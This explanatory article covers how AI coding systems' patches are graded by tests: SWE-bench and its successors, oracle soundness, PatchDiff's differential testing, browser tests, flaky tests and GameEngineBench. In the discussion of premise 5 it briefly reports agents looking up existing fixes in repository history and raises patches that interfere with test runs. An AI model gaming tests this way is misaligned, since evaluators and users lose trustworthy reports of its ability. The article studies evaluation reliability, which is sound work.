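# Judging whether an AI's software fix is correct: end-to-end tests, unit tests and their errors

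## How an AI's software fix is graded

AI coding systems use a large language model to read and change existing software, usually to repair a fault or add a feature. Researchers and companies compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a common scoring rule. For software repair, the usual rule is to run a set of tests on the changed program and count the task as solved if they pass. Nobody has to read the change, which makes it practical to score a system on hundreds of tasks at a time. However, programmers can usually repair a fault in many different ways, and a test checks only the behaviour its author thought to check. A passed test is evidence that a fix is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the task, the tests and how the system arrived at its answer.

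Programmers keep a project's source code in a repository, a folder that also stores the record of past changes. Users and developers report bugs or request features by opening an issue, a written ticket. A programmer responds to an issue with a patch, a file that lists which lines of the source code to delete and which to insert. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, programmers submit patches as pull requests. The project's maintainers discuss a pull request, ask for changes and, if satisfied, merge it into the project. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. A unit test calls a single function or component directly, whereas an end-to-end test operates the whole program as a user or client would. Projects keep their tests in the repository next to the code, and pull requests often include new tests.

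### One grading run, step by step

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from this routine. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. They then split each one in two. The edits to test files became the hidden tests, which the AI system does not see while it works. All other edits became the reference patch (also called the gold patch), which is the change the developers made.

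SWE-bench sorts its tests by running them on the old code twice, once without the reference patch and once with it. A test that fails without the patch and passes with it is called a fail-to-pass test, and is used to judge whether a fix resolves the issue. A test that passes both times is called a pass-to-pass test, and is used to check that a fix doesn't break behaviour that already worked. SWE-bench excluded every task that had no fail-to-pass test or whose software would not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks.

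OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints a small task from this collection, based on SymPy, a Python library for algebra. According to the issue, a function named `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` with an error about a variable that has no value yet. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the developers' fix. In the 2023 experiments, a model got a selection of files and wrote a patch in a single pass. Present-day agents open files, run commands and try out their changes before producing a patch.

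The grader then takes a fresh copy of the old code, installs it, adds the developers' tests and applies the system's patch. If the patch does not apply, a script cleans up its line numbers and surrounding context and tries once more. If that fails too, the system scores zero. The grader runs the tests and sorts the results in the log into passes and failures. For the SymPy task, the developers had added a line that checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`, which is the example given in the issue. The system solves the task only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

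A failing run looks the same until the last step. In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, one heading was formatted wrongly when a particular setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, edited the right function but wrote the change as though the setting were always on. The patch failed a hidden test that builds the documentation with the setting off, so it scored nothing.

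The number of tests varies a lot between tasks. On average, a task has an issue of 195 words, a codebase of 438,000 lines and about 121 tests, nine of them fail-to-pass. A few tasks with hundreds of tests pull the test averages up. In 60% of tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the patch has dealt with the issue. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, so the pass-to-pass tests may not catch a patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project.

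Older benchmarks for automated program repair, SWE-bench's field, supplied test cases that exposed the bug. Martinez and Franch (2026) note in *What's in a Benchmark?* that SWE-bench does not, which they consider more realistic because developers have no such test when a bug report comes in. The wording of the issue also matters more, since the system has to infer from it and the surrounding code what the hidden tests will require.

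### Three versions of the benchmark

The original SWE-bench of 2023 has those 2,294 Python tasks, which its makers selected largely with automatic filters. In 2024, OpenAI worked with them to release SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that remained after 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the originals for unclear issues and unfair tests. SWE-bench Pro, a new and harder collection from the company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Its reference patches average 107 lines across four files, and each task comes with added written requirements.

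SWE-Bench Pro has a public set of 731 tasks, a private set of 858 and a further 276 from start-ups' private code. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists the languages of the public tasks as Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. If the tests expect a function or class with a certain name, the task description states it. Pro keeps the earlier grading rule, in which fail-to-pass tests check the change and pass-to-pass tests check behaviour that should stay the same.

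Scores on all of these rose fast. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. By February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9% and progress had slowed, but it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) raised that question, withdrew the company's support for Verified and recommended Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation after an audit found many faulty tasks. By then, frontier models' scores on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

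The procedure is still used despite the withdrawals. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes scores on these benchmarks as a routine part of model launches and of companies' decisions about which tools to buy. Companies also copy the method in private benchmarks. The data company Snowflake built one from 65 of its own merged pull requests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* explains that, as in SWE-bench, the hidden tests that came with each pull request decide pass or fail. A flaw in the grading rule, rather than in one benchmark's tasks, would therefore also affect these private benchmarks.

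### A discount code that works twice

Real tasks involve a lot of unfamiliar code, so this example is invented. An online shop offers a discount code for 10% off. A customer with a 100-euro cart enters it, and the price drops to 90 euros. The customer enters it again, the server takes off another 10%, and the price drops to 81. Someone opens an issue: "The discount code works twice. My cart went down to 81 euros and it should have stayed at 90."

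Suppose that three AI systems each submit a patch.

- **Patch A** makes the server check whether the cart already has the code. If it does, the server refuses the second attempt and returns an error message.
- **Patch B** changes how the server stores the codes on a cart, from a list to a set. A set is a data structure that holds at most one copy of anything, so entering the code again has no effect and the customer sees no error.
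- **Patch C** leaves the server alone and disables the "Apply" button on the web page after one click.

Patches A and B are both correct because the server calculates a price of 90 euros whatever the customer does. Only one of them shows the customer an error, but the issue includes no requirement about that. Patch C hides the fault. A customer who clicks once and pays will see the correct price, but anyone who opens the cart in a second browser tab or sends the request directly to the server can still get the discount twice.

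A grader makes a wrong acceptance if it passes patch C, which is incorrect, and a wrong rejection if it fails patch A or patch B, which are correct. Many papers call these errors false positives and false negatives. Deng and colleagues, for instance, call it a false negative when tests reject a valid solution because its function names differ from the expected ones. Program repair researchers call any patch that passes the grading tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

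Let *W* be the set of all patches that produce the wanted behaviour, and *P* the set of all patches that pass the tests. A perfect grader would have *P* = *W*. Wrong acceptances are the patches in *P* but outside *W*, and wrong rejections are the patches in *W* but outside *P*. Because a patch has to pass every test, adding a test can only shrink *P* or leave it unchanged. An extra test may therefore remove wrong acceptances, but it can never remove a wrong rejection and may create new ones.

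### What a verdict assumes

OpenAI stated the usual inference without qualification in its 2024 announcement: if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". This and the other conclusions that people draw from test results depend on some or all of the following premises.

1. The task settles which behaviour is the right one.
2. The tests can observe that behaviour.
3. Every patch that lacks the behaviour fails.
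4. Every patch that has the behaviour passes.
5. A pass comes from solving the task.
6. Behaviour is all that matters.

Concluding that a fix is correct because it passed requires premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. Concluding that it is incorrect because it failed requires premise 4. Concluding that it is fit to merge because it passed requires premises 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. A benchmark score relies on the first two inferences, because it counts each pass as a success and each failure as a shortcoming of the system.

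Premise 1 holds for the shop's price, which the issue gives as 90 euros, but not for the error message. A grader that checks the message is enforcing a decision that nobody wrote down. When a task leaves the behaviour open, "correct" has no definite meaning, and the tests enforce whichever reading the original developers chose.

Premises 2 and 3 are similar but fail for different reasons. If a fault appears only in the browser and every test calls functions on the server, adding checks to those tests won't find it, and the grader needs another kind of test. If the tests can reach the faulty behaviour but never try the input that triggers it, one more test case would catch it. In the notation above, premise 3 means that *P* lies inside *W*.

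Premise 4 is the converse, that *W* lies inside *P*. Tests that require unstated details can make it false, and so can problems unrelated to the patch. OpenAI's 2024 review found that some SWE-bench environments were hard to set up reliably, so tests could fail regardless of the solution. Flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code, have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues guarded against these by running the tests on the reference patch several times and dropping any task with inconsistent results. That check shows only that one correct patch passes reliably. In the shop example, a test suite written around patch A could pass it every time and still reject patch B.

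Premise 5 concerns how the patch came to pass. The patch might have interfered with the test run, in which case the pass is no evidence of how the software behaves. Or the system might have copied an existing fix, for example from the repository's own history, where CAIS caught agents looking up fixes. A copied fix can be correct, and someone who only wants that bug fixed may not mind. But a benchmark score is meant to predict how the system will do on new bugs, which have no existing fix to copy.

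Premise 6 goes beyond correctness in the narrow sense. Maintainers have to work with a change after they merge it, so they may turn down a patch that gets the price right if it is slow, hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the code. Jimenez and colleagues conceded in 2023 that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable performance, because they often found model-written code less comprehensive, efficient or readable than code written by people.

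## What counts as correct when many patches are valid

Patches A and B both repair the shop's discount code, although only patch A shows the customer an error message. A definition of correctness has to leave room for such differences. For each input *x* that a program may legitimately receive, let *R*(*x*) be the set of results that the requirements permit. The input includes settings and stored data as well as what the user types. The result includes anything that matters to users or to other programs, such as a price or an error. If *p*(*x*) stands for what the program does with *x* after patch *p*, then *p* is correct when

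*p*(*x*) ∈ *R*(*x*) for every legitimate input *x*.

The patches that meet this condition form the set *W* from the previous section. When a customer enters the discount code twice, *R*(*x*) contains every response that leaves the price at 90 euros, with or without an error message.

Graders rarely have *R* in writing, so they use something easier to check. The crudest substitute is an exact text match with the reference patch. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked at 133 AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and only 15 were identical to the developers' code. A text comparison would have rejected the other 118, regardless of how they behaved.

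Comparing behaviour is more sensible. If *r* is the reference patch, the grader requires *p*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) for every *x*. Any patch that meets this standard is correct, provided the reference patch is. But the standard is too strict wherever the issue leaves a choice open. If the shop's developers had merged patch A, patch B would fail the comparison because it shows no error.

The wording of the issue alone is too weak a standard for judging a patch. Suppose the shop has always let customers combine a discount code with a free-delivery code. A patch that limits every cart to one code does what the author of the issue wanted, but customers can no longer combine the two. The issue doesn't mention free delivery because nobody expected a fix to affect it. Most of a project's requirements are also left out of issues and exist in the program's current behaviour, in its documentation or only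 in the maintainers' heads.

### The test-oracle problem

A computer can quickly run a program on a new input, but someone or something then has to decide whether the result is right. Software engineers call whatever makes this decision a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the test-oracle problem. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker described an extreme form of it, in which people write a program precisely because they don't know the answer, and so have nothing to compare its output to. She called such programs non-testable.

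Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed the research on the problem and gave it a formal vocabulary. They define an oracle *D* as a function that accepts or rejects an observed piece of behaviour *a*, meaning an input together with the program's response. They also imagine a ground truth *G* that always gives the right answer, though they concede that nobody can know it in any but the most trivial cases. An oracle can then have two virtues:

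- It is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that it accepts only right behaviour.
- It is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts all right behaviour.

An unsound oracle accepts some incorrect patches, and an incomplete one rejects some correct patches. Barr and colleagues say that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

These definitions apply to one observed response, not to a whole patch. Premise 3 can fail even if every check in a test suite is sound, because the suite may omit the input that a patch handles incorrectly.

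Some oracles come from a formal specification, but few projects have one. Barr and colleagues describe several alternatives, and SWE-bench relies on two of them. For the repaired behaviour, the oracle is the judgement of the developer who wrote the expected value into the test. For everything else, it is largely the old version of the program, on the assumption that whatever worked before should still work the same way. That assumption is reasonable for a bug fix but fails when someone has asked to change existing behaviour.

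Davis and Weyuker proposed another substitute, the pseudo-oracle, for programs that are otherwise non-testable. A second team writes the program independently, and the tester runs both versions on the same input and checks that their outputs agree. The reference patch can serve as the second version when an AI system has repaired the same fault. Like any pseudo-oracle, it is fallible, because two versions can agree on a wrong answer or disagree when both are right.

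### Differential testing

Comparing two programs in this way can be automated on a large scale. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company Digital did it with compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. They generated random C programs and compiled each one with several compilers. If the resulting programs printed different output, one of the compilers might have a bug. The engineers then only had to examine the disagreements, which were rare in compilers good enough to use.

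A disagreement between compilers did not always mean a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. For instance, it doesn't define what happens when a program shifts a number by more binary digits than the number has. McKeeman regenerated each suspicious program with checks built into its arithmetic, and discarded the test if a check showed that the program had broken the standard's rules. He also printed decimal numbers to only a few digits, because he wasn't interested in small rounding differences.

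Both steps depend on knowing which differences are allowed. McKeeman could look that up in the C standard, but someone comparing two patches for an open-source project usually has only a short issue and the existing code to go on.

### How PatchDiff separates two patches

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that applies differential testing to two versions of a project, one with the AI system's patch and the other with the reference patch. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments. For the rest, it must find a suitable place to test, because a patch often changes a small internal function that no test calls directly.

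PatchDiff runs all the project's tests on both versions and records each chain of function calls that leads from a test to a changed function. The first function in each chain that is not part of the tests becomes a target. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably have definite expectations about it. PatchDiff selects at most ten targets per patch, giving priority to those with the shortest chains because a model can more easily work out how the change will affect their results.

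A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then receives both patches, the target function, the surrounding code and an example chain of calls from each version. It is instructed to compare the patches and write a test file that passes with one and fails with the other. It makes ten attempts per target. If an attempt doesn't distinguish the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model has two rounds to repair those tests so that they pass with the reference patch.

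Finally, PatchDiff discards tests that reach the changed code through a function other than a target. To filter out flaky tests, it runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The general-purpose test generators Pynguin and CoverUp did much worse at this job. PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of the 133 patches mentioned above, while they found none. The comparison is a little unfair because the generators mostly failed to run. Pynguin produced tests for three of the patches and CoverUp for 40.

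A test that remains after PatchDiff's filtering proves that the two patches behave differently on some input. PatchDiff does not establish what the program should do, so a person still has to decide whether the difference matters.

### Results for three repair tools

Wang and colleagues applied this method to the plausible patches of three tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified. The tools date from around the end of 2024, and stronger ones soon overtook them. By September 2025, the best entry Martinez and Franch found on the Verified leaderboard had reached 76.8%. The error rates below may not hold for current systems, so the study is useful here mainly for its method and its distinction between a different patch and a wrong one.

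Before using PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the plausible patches, including the test files that SWE-bench leaves out. They ignored failures that were only about coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the end of a line, and repeated the relevant tests on the reference patch to rule out flaky ones.

| Tool | Plausible patches (score) | Fail the project's wider tests | Score without those patches | Behave differently from the reference patch |
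|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 (62.2%) | 26 (8.4%) | 57.0% | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 (60.2%) | 23 (7.6%) | 55.6% | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 (53.0%) | 19 (7.2%) | 49.2% | 72 (27.2%) |

Across the three tools, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed a test that the reference patch passes. One was CodeStory's patch for Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to make Django encode visitors' session data in an older format when a certain setting is on. CodeStory's patch passed the hidden tests but failed a test in another file, apparently because Django's existing decoding function could not read the new code's output. The issue was about encoding, and the requirement that the decoding function could read the result came from the rest of the project.

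PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 plausible patches (29.6%). Of these, 215 had passed all the project's own tests, so running more of the existing tests would not have exposed them. Removing all 260 would be justified only if every difference in behaviour were an error. It would lower the tools' scores by about 17 points on average and shrink LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2.

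### A patch that silences a check

In CodeStory's patch for the task sympy-22714, the difference does reveal a mistake. SymPy can represent points in a plane, but it raises an error if a coordinate is imaginary, i.e. involves *i*, the square root of −1. Users can also switch off evaluation, so that SymPy leaves expressions as they are instead of simplifying them. According to the issue, with evaluation off, SymPy raised this error even for the point (1, 2).

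The bug was in how SymPy checked the coordinates. It called `im` to get each coordinate's imaginary part and raised the error if Python treated the result as true. Normally, `im(1)` simplifies to 0, which Python treats as false. With evaluation off, the result stayed an unsimplified expression, which Python treated as true whatever the coordinate was.

The developers replaced the condition `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, so that SymPy raises the error only if it can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory's patch kept the faulty condition and put `if evaluate:` in front of it, so the check no longer runs when evaluation is off.

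| Point | Evaluation | Before the fix | CodeStory's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | point created | point created | point created |
| (1, 2) | off | error | point created | point created |
| (*i*, 1) | on | error | error | error |
| (*i*, 1) | off | error | point created | error |

The two patches differ only in the last row, which the project's tests do not cover. In SymPy's test file, the test for this fault only creates the point (1, 2) with evaluation off, and the tests for the imaginary-coordinate error all run with evaluation on. These tests are sound, but none combines an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off, which would expose CodeStory's patch. PatchDiff supplied a test that does, checking that creating the point (*i*, 1) with evaluation off raises an error.

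Wang and colleagues counted CodeStory's patch as incorrect because it satisfies the issue but breaks something that worked. Before the patch, SymPy raised an error for imaginary coordinates even when evaluation was switched off, and no one had asked for that to change. The issue doesn't demand an error in that case, and a user who switches off evaluation might want to switch off the check too. But SymPy's documentation for points presents the setting as a way to stop decimal numbers from turning into fractions, which is no reason to allow imaginary coordinates.

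### Different, wrong and undecided

To find out how often divergent patches are incorrect, Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand. One author compared each patch with the issue, the reference patch and the test results, and consulted a second author about doubtful cases. They judged 22 patches (28.6%) incorrect and four (5.2%) correct, and could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%).

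Half of the 22 incorrect patches broke something unrelated to the issue, as in sympy-22714. Six fixed the fault for only some inputs. Three made a harmful, unnecessary change, such as duplicating a line so that the same item was put into a list twice. The last two had simple coding errors; one of them referred to an error type it never defined. The project's wider tests caught only 11 of the 22.

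Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference patch only because the developers had also made a change the issue didn't require. The other two differed on invalid inputs, for which there is no correct output.

The 51 undecided patches differ from the reference patch in a detail that the issue does not specify. One of them concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Saving a chart to a file crashed because the chart held a reference to its canvas, the object that displays it on the screen, and Python could not save the canvas. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas when saving and leaves it empty when the chart is loaded again, which is a common way to handle such problems. The reference patch looks up the canvas whenever code needs it, so it is still available after loading. Both patches stop the crash. If Matplotlib requires a loaded chart to have a canvas, *R*(*x*) contains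 only the reference patch's result and CodeStory's patch is wrong; otherwise, *R*(*x*) contains both results. Wang and colleagues found no answer in the issue or the repository.

The reference patch should not automatically decide such cases. Maintainers can accept a patch without having thought about the detail in question, and sometimes the reference patch is the worse of the two. In another SymPy task, the bug was in the code that turns formulas into Python. For tuples (fixed lists of values) with one element, SymPy left out the comma that Python needs after the element, as in `(1,)`. LearnByInteract's patch adds the comma but leaves empty tuples alone. The reference patch adds it to every tuple, so an empty one becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. Wang and colleagues present the two patches only as an example of diverging implementations, but a grader that required the reference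 behaviour would reject correct output for empty tuples.

The study's main estimate depends on how it treats the undecided patches. If 22 of 77 divergent patches are incorrect, then about 74 of all 260 divergent patches should be. Another 23 patches failed the project's wider tests without PatchDiff finding a difference, which brings the total to about 97 incorrect patches out of 877, or 11%. Such patches inflated the tools' scores by an average of 6.2 percentage points according to the abstract, but 6.4 according to the introduction and results section. The higher figure is right, or close to it, because 11.0% of the tools' average score of 58.5% is 6.4 points, and the unrounded counts give 6.5.

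The sample of 77 is small, and its margin of error of about nine points in either direction would put the share of incorrect patches between roughly 8% and 14%. The undecided cases matter much more, because the calculation counts none of them as incorrect. If all 51 were incorrect, the share would be about 31% and the scores would be inflated by 18 points. It is unlikely that all or none of them are incorrect, but a better test generator could not narrow the range, because that requires a decision about what the software should do.

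Even the 11% figure may miss some mistakes. PatchDiff found no difference between the reference patch and about 70% of the plausible patches, but they could still behave differently. No method can always determine whether two programs will differ on some input, as *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out. PatchDiff also used a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might have found more differences. The section on weak tests covers later estimates.

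Wang and colleagues suggest that repair tools should notice when an issue leaves a requirement open and ask the user about it. A programmer unsure about Matplotlib's canvas could ask in the pull request discussion, but an AI system on SWE-bench has nobody to ask.

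## Unit tests and end-to-end tests: what each can observe

A test can check only the behaviour it can observe, even when everyone agrees on what the program should do. A unit test calls a function or component directly, so it needs no browser or running server, usually finishes in milliseconds, and shows roughly where the fault lies. An end-to-end test has to start the whole program first. That can be as simple as running a command-line tool on a file that used to crash it, but web applications need more preparation.

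### An end-to-end test, step by step

For the online shop with the faulty discount code, a grader could proceed like this:

1. Apply the patch to a clean copy of the old code and build the shop.
2. Start the database and the web server, and wait until the server answers.
3. Load known data: one customer, a cart worth 100 euros and a code, SAVE10, for 10% off.
4. Open the cart page in a browser, type the code and click "Apply".
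5. Wait for the server to respond and the page to change.
6. Check that the visible total is 90 euros.
7. Delete the data, so that the next test starts from the same state.

Steps 4 to 6 are usually a script for a browser-automation tool such as Playwright:

```
await page.goto('/cart');
await page.getByLabel('Discount code').fill('SAVE10');
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Apply' }).click();
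await expect(page.getByTestId('total')).toHaveText('€90.00');
```

The last line makes Playwright reread the total until it matches or a time limit runs out, which is five seconds by default. The script mentions no function, class or file from the shop's source code, so a programmer can reorganise the server completely without affecting it. Fixed checks like the one in the last line determine the verdict. Some graders instead let an AI model use the browser and judge the result, which a later section covers.

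### Four tests for the discount code

Patch A makes the server refuse a repeated code, patch B stores codes in a set, and patch C only disables the button. Suppose patch A puts its check in a new function, `has_code`, and the developers write a unit test that imports it. Patch B has no such function, so the test file crashes at the import and every test in it fails, including any unrelated to discounts. The grader therefore rejects patch B, even though the patch is correct. It also rejects patch C, but only because `has_code` is missing, which doesn't affect the price.

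A different unit test would avoid this. The old server must already have had some function for applying a code, say `apply_code`. A test that calls it twice and then checks the cart's total gives the right verdict on all three patches. Patch C fails because it left the server unchanged, so the total drops to 81.

The browser script can also try the code twice, by clicking "Apply" again after the total reaches 90. Because the total already reads 90 before the second click, a check that runs immediately can pass even on the unrepaired shop. The script has to let any request triggered by the click finish first. Playwright also normally waits for a disabled button to become enabled, and times out if it doesn't. Patch C would fail for that reason, but so would a correct patch that repaired the server and also disabled the button. The script can instead force the click, which has no effect on a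 disabled button, just as a customer's click would have none. The total then stays at 90, and patch C passes.

To expose patch C, the script has to reload the page, which enables the button again, and then re-enter the code.

| Test | Patch A (correct) | Patch B (correct) | Patch C (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test that imports `has_code` | pass | fail | fail |
| Unit test that calls `apply_code` twice | pass | pass | fail |
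| Browser test that clicks twice | pass | pass | pass |
| Browser test that re-enters the code after a reload | pass | pass | fail |

End-to-end tests do not depend on the names inside the code, but they do not necessarily cover more behaviour than unit tests. The second unit test catches patch C, but the first browser test misses it because whoever wrote it didn't think of reloading the page. However, a browser test can catch a patch that corrects the price on the server but leaves 81 euros on the page, which both unit tests would miss.

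### What the browser script depends on

The script finds the button by its text and the total by a label that programmers put in the page for testing. If a patch changes the button's text to "Apply code", displays the total as "90,00 €" or drops the label, the test fails even though customers can use the shop as before.

For a bug fix, the existing page usually determines these details, and most patches will leave them alone. A new feature is harder to test. If an issue asks for a way to remove a code from the cart, one programmer might add a button called "Remove" and another a small cross. A script can find both only if the task states what the control must be called. SWE-Bench Pro's task descriptions already name the functions and classes, and task descriptions for browser tests need to name anything new that the script has to find or read.

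The starting data can make an end-to-end test depend on the source code again. Patch B changes how the server stores codes, so a script that writes a cart directly into the database in the old format might break patch B before the browser opens. Creating the cart through the shop's pages would avoid this. Tests that use outside services also depend on those services. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) mentions that website changes broke checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

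### Flaky tests

Browser tests also have more ways to be flaky, i.e. to pass on some runs and fail on others when the code hasn't changed. In *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests*, Romano, Song and colleagues (2021) collected 235 flaky tests of user interfaces, 152 from web projects and 83 from Android. To find the web tests, they searched the messages of 2.6 million code changes for words such as "flaky" or "intermittent" and read the 3,516 matches. They then used each change and the discussion around it to work out why the test had been flaky.

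| Cause | Web tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test acts before data, a page element or an animation is ready | 79 | A test creates a label and looks for it before the server has stored it |
| The browser, operating system or window size differs | 25 | Some browsers open a smaller window, which cuts off a drop-down list |
| The test uses the testing tool wrongly, or the tool misbehaves or selects the wrong element | 23 | Two elements on a page both take the keyboard focus |
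| The test's own logic is faulty | 25 | A test demands that two clock readings match, but they can fall in different seconds |

Waiting problems caused just over half of the flaky web tests, compared with about a third of the flaky Android tests. In one project, the script waited until a button was displayed and then clicked it, but sometimes another element was still covering the button. The sample contains only tests that developers noticed, described in recognisable words and acted on, so these shares may not hold for flaky tests in general.

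In 51 of the 152 web cases, developers removed the test instead of repairing it. In another 14, they added or lengthened a delay; the web framework Next.js, for instance, raised one from three seconds to ten. A longer delay makes a failure less likely but doesn't remove its cause, and it slows every run. Waiting for a specific state, as Playwright does in the script above, is more reliable than waiting for a fixed time, but the test must still wait for the right state. *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023) reproduced 49 web tests with waiting problems and traced 34 of them to waits for page elements and 15 to fixed times.

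The cause of a flaky browser test is hard to find by reading the test. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky end-to-end tests from 26 projects, written for the browser-testing tools Playwright or Cypress. The test code and the log of the failed run were enough to identify a cause for 36 of them (42%). A benchmark author therefore has to run the tests repeatedly, and the conditions of those runs matter.

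Running every patch in the same container, an isolated environment with fixed software versions, prevents some failures. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) linked 28 flaky tests to the operating system, 17 to the browser setup and five to the version of Node.js, the program that ran them. A container can keep all three constant, but it does not guarantee the same amount of processor time on a busy machine.

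In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) measured how computing resources affect flaky tests. They ran the tests of 52 Java, JavaScript and Python projects, most of them from earlier research on flaky tests, 300 times under every combination of normal and restricted processor, memory, disk and network. For 46.5% of the flaky tests, the failure rate depended on the resources, and the processor had the largest effect. One test failed twice in 300 runs with four processor cores and 80 times with a tenth of a core.

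The usual precaution of running the tests repeatedly on the reference patch can miss flaky tests. PatchDiff uses 20 runs, and a test that fails twice in 300 runs has an 87% chance of passing all 20. For a test that fails 80 times in 300, the chance is about 0.2%. Silva and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the machine's resources when looking for flaky tests and giving it ample resources when the result counts.

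Small failure rates add up when a patch has to pass every test, of which SWE-bench has about 121 per task on average. If each test had a one in 1,000 chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the patch, independently of the others, a correct patch would fail 11% of the time. But *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that flaky tests often fail together in the same run and for the same reason. This reduces the number of spoiled runs, since 20 failures in the same run spoil only that run.

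Flaky tests can also cause wrong acceptances. If the browser script reads the total too soon after the second click, it sometimes detects the old fault, but sometimes it reads 90 before the price changes and passes the faulty fix.

### Machine resources and coding-agent scores

An AI agent also uses the machine while it works on the task, so limited resources can affect its score before grading begins. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings. The strictest killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, and the loosest imposed no limit.

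Without a resource limit, the score was six percentage points higher than under the strictest limit. As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost four because the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries. The first increase in resources therefore made the measurement more reliable, while further increases made the tasks easier.

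The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic says time limits can also matter but gives no figure. It advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the systems ran under matching conditions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new resource settings chosen with Anthropic's method and gives agents eight hours for every task. It also includes revisions to 19 tasks that had flaky checks or faulty specifications.

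Agents can also behave differently on each attempt at the same task, which is easy to mistake for flakiness in the tests. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes this variation from flaky tests, which return different verdicts on the same code. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they counted. To isolate flaky tests, a grader has to keep the patch fixed and rerun only the tests.

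### GameEngineBench

Two benchmarks from 2026 use end-to-end tests written specifically for them rather than taken from pull requests. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) used nine existing projects built on Unreal Engine 5, a framework for video games. For each of 110 tasks, they removed a feature from the C++ code and asked agents to write it again from a description of its behaviour. The tasks are larger than typical bug fixes, with reference solutions that add a median of 389 lines.

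The benchmark has 1,114 hidden tests: 253 unit tests, 498 integration tests, 362 end-to-end tests and one that only inspects the source code. An integration test here puts several components into an artificial game world. An end-to-end test runs a complete game session. In 71 tasks, other copies of the game, called clients, join the session over a network.

Suppose the missing feature is a character's health. A unit test can check how the code calculates damage, and an integration test can check that a character in one world loses health. The end-to-end test checks whether other players' copies of the game receive the new value. It waits until the character exists on both the server and a client, applies damage on the server, and then checks the character's health on the client after each frame until it changes or time runs out.

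La and colleagues graded 1,210 submissions from eleven combinations of model and agent software, the best of which solved 46.4% of the tasks. Of the 493 submissions that passed all the lower-level tests, 209 (42%) failed at least one end-to-end test. That share makes the lower-level tests look worse than they are, because La and colleagues test each requirement at the lowest level that can observe it, which leaves some tasks with few or no lower-level tests. One task has only a single end-to-end test, so any submission that compiles counts as passing its lower-level tests. Among tasks that also have integration tests, 69 of 269 such submissions (26%) failed an end-to-end test, which is still a large number of faults that appeared only in a full session.

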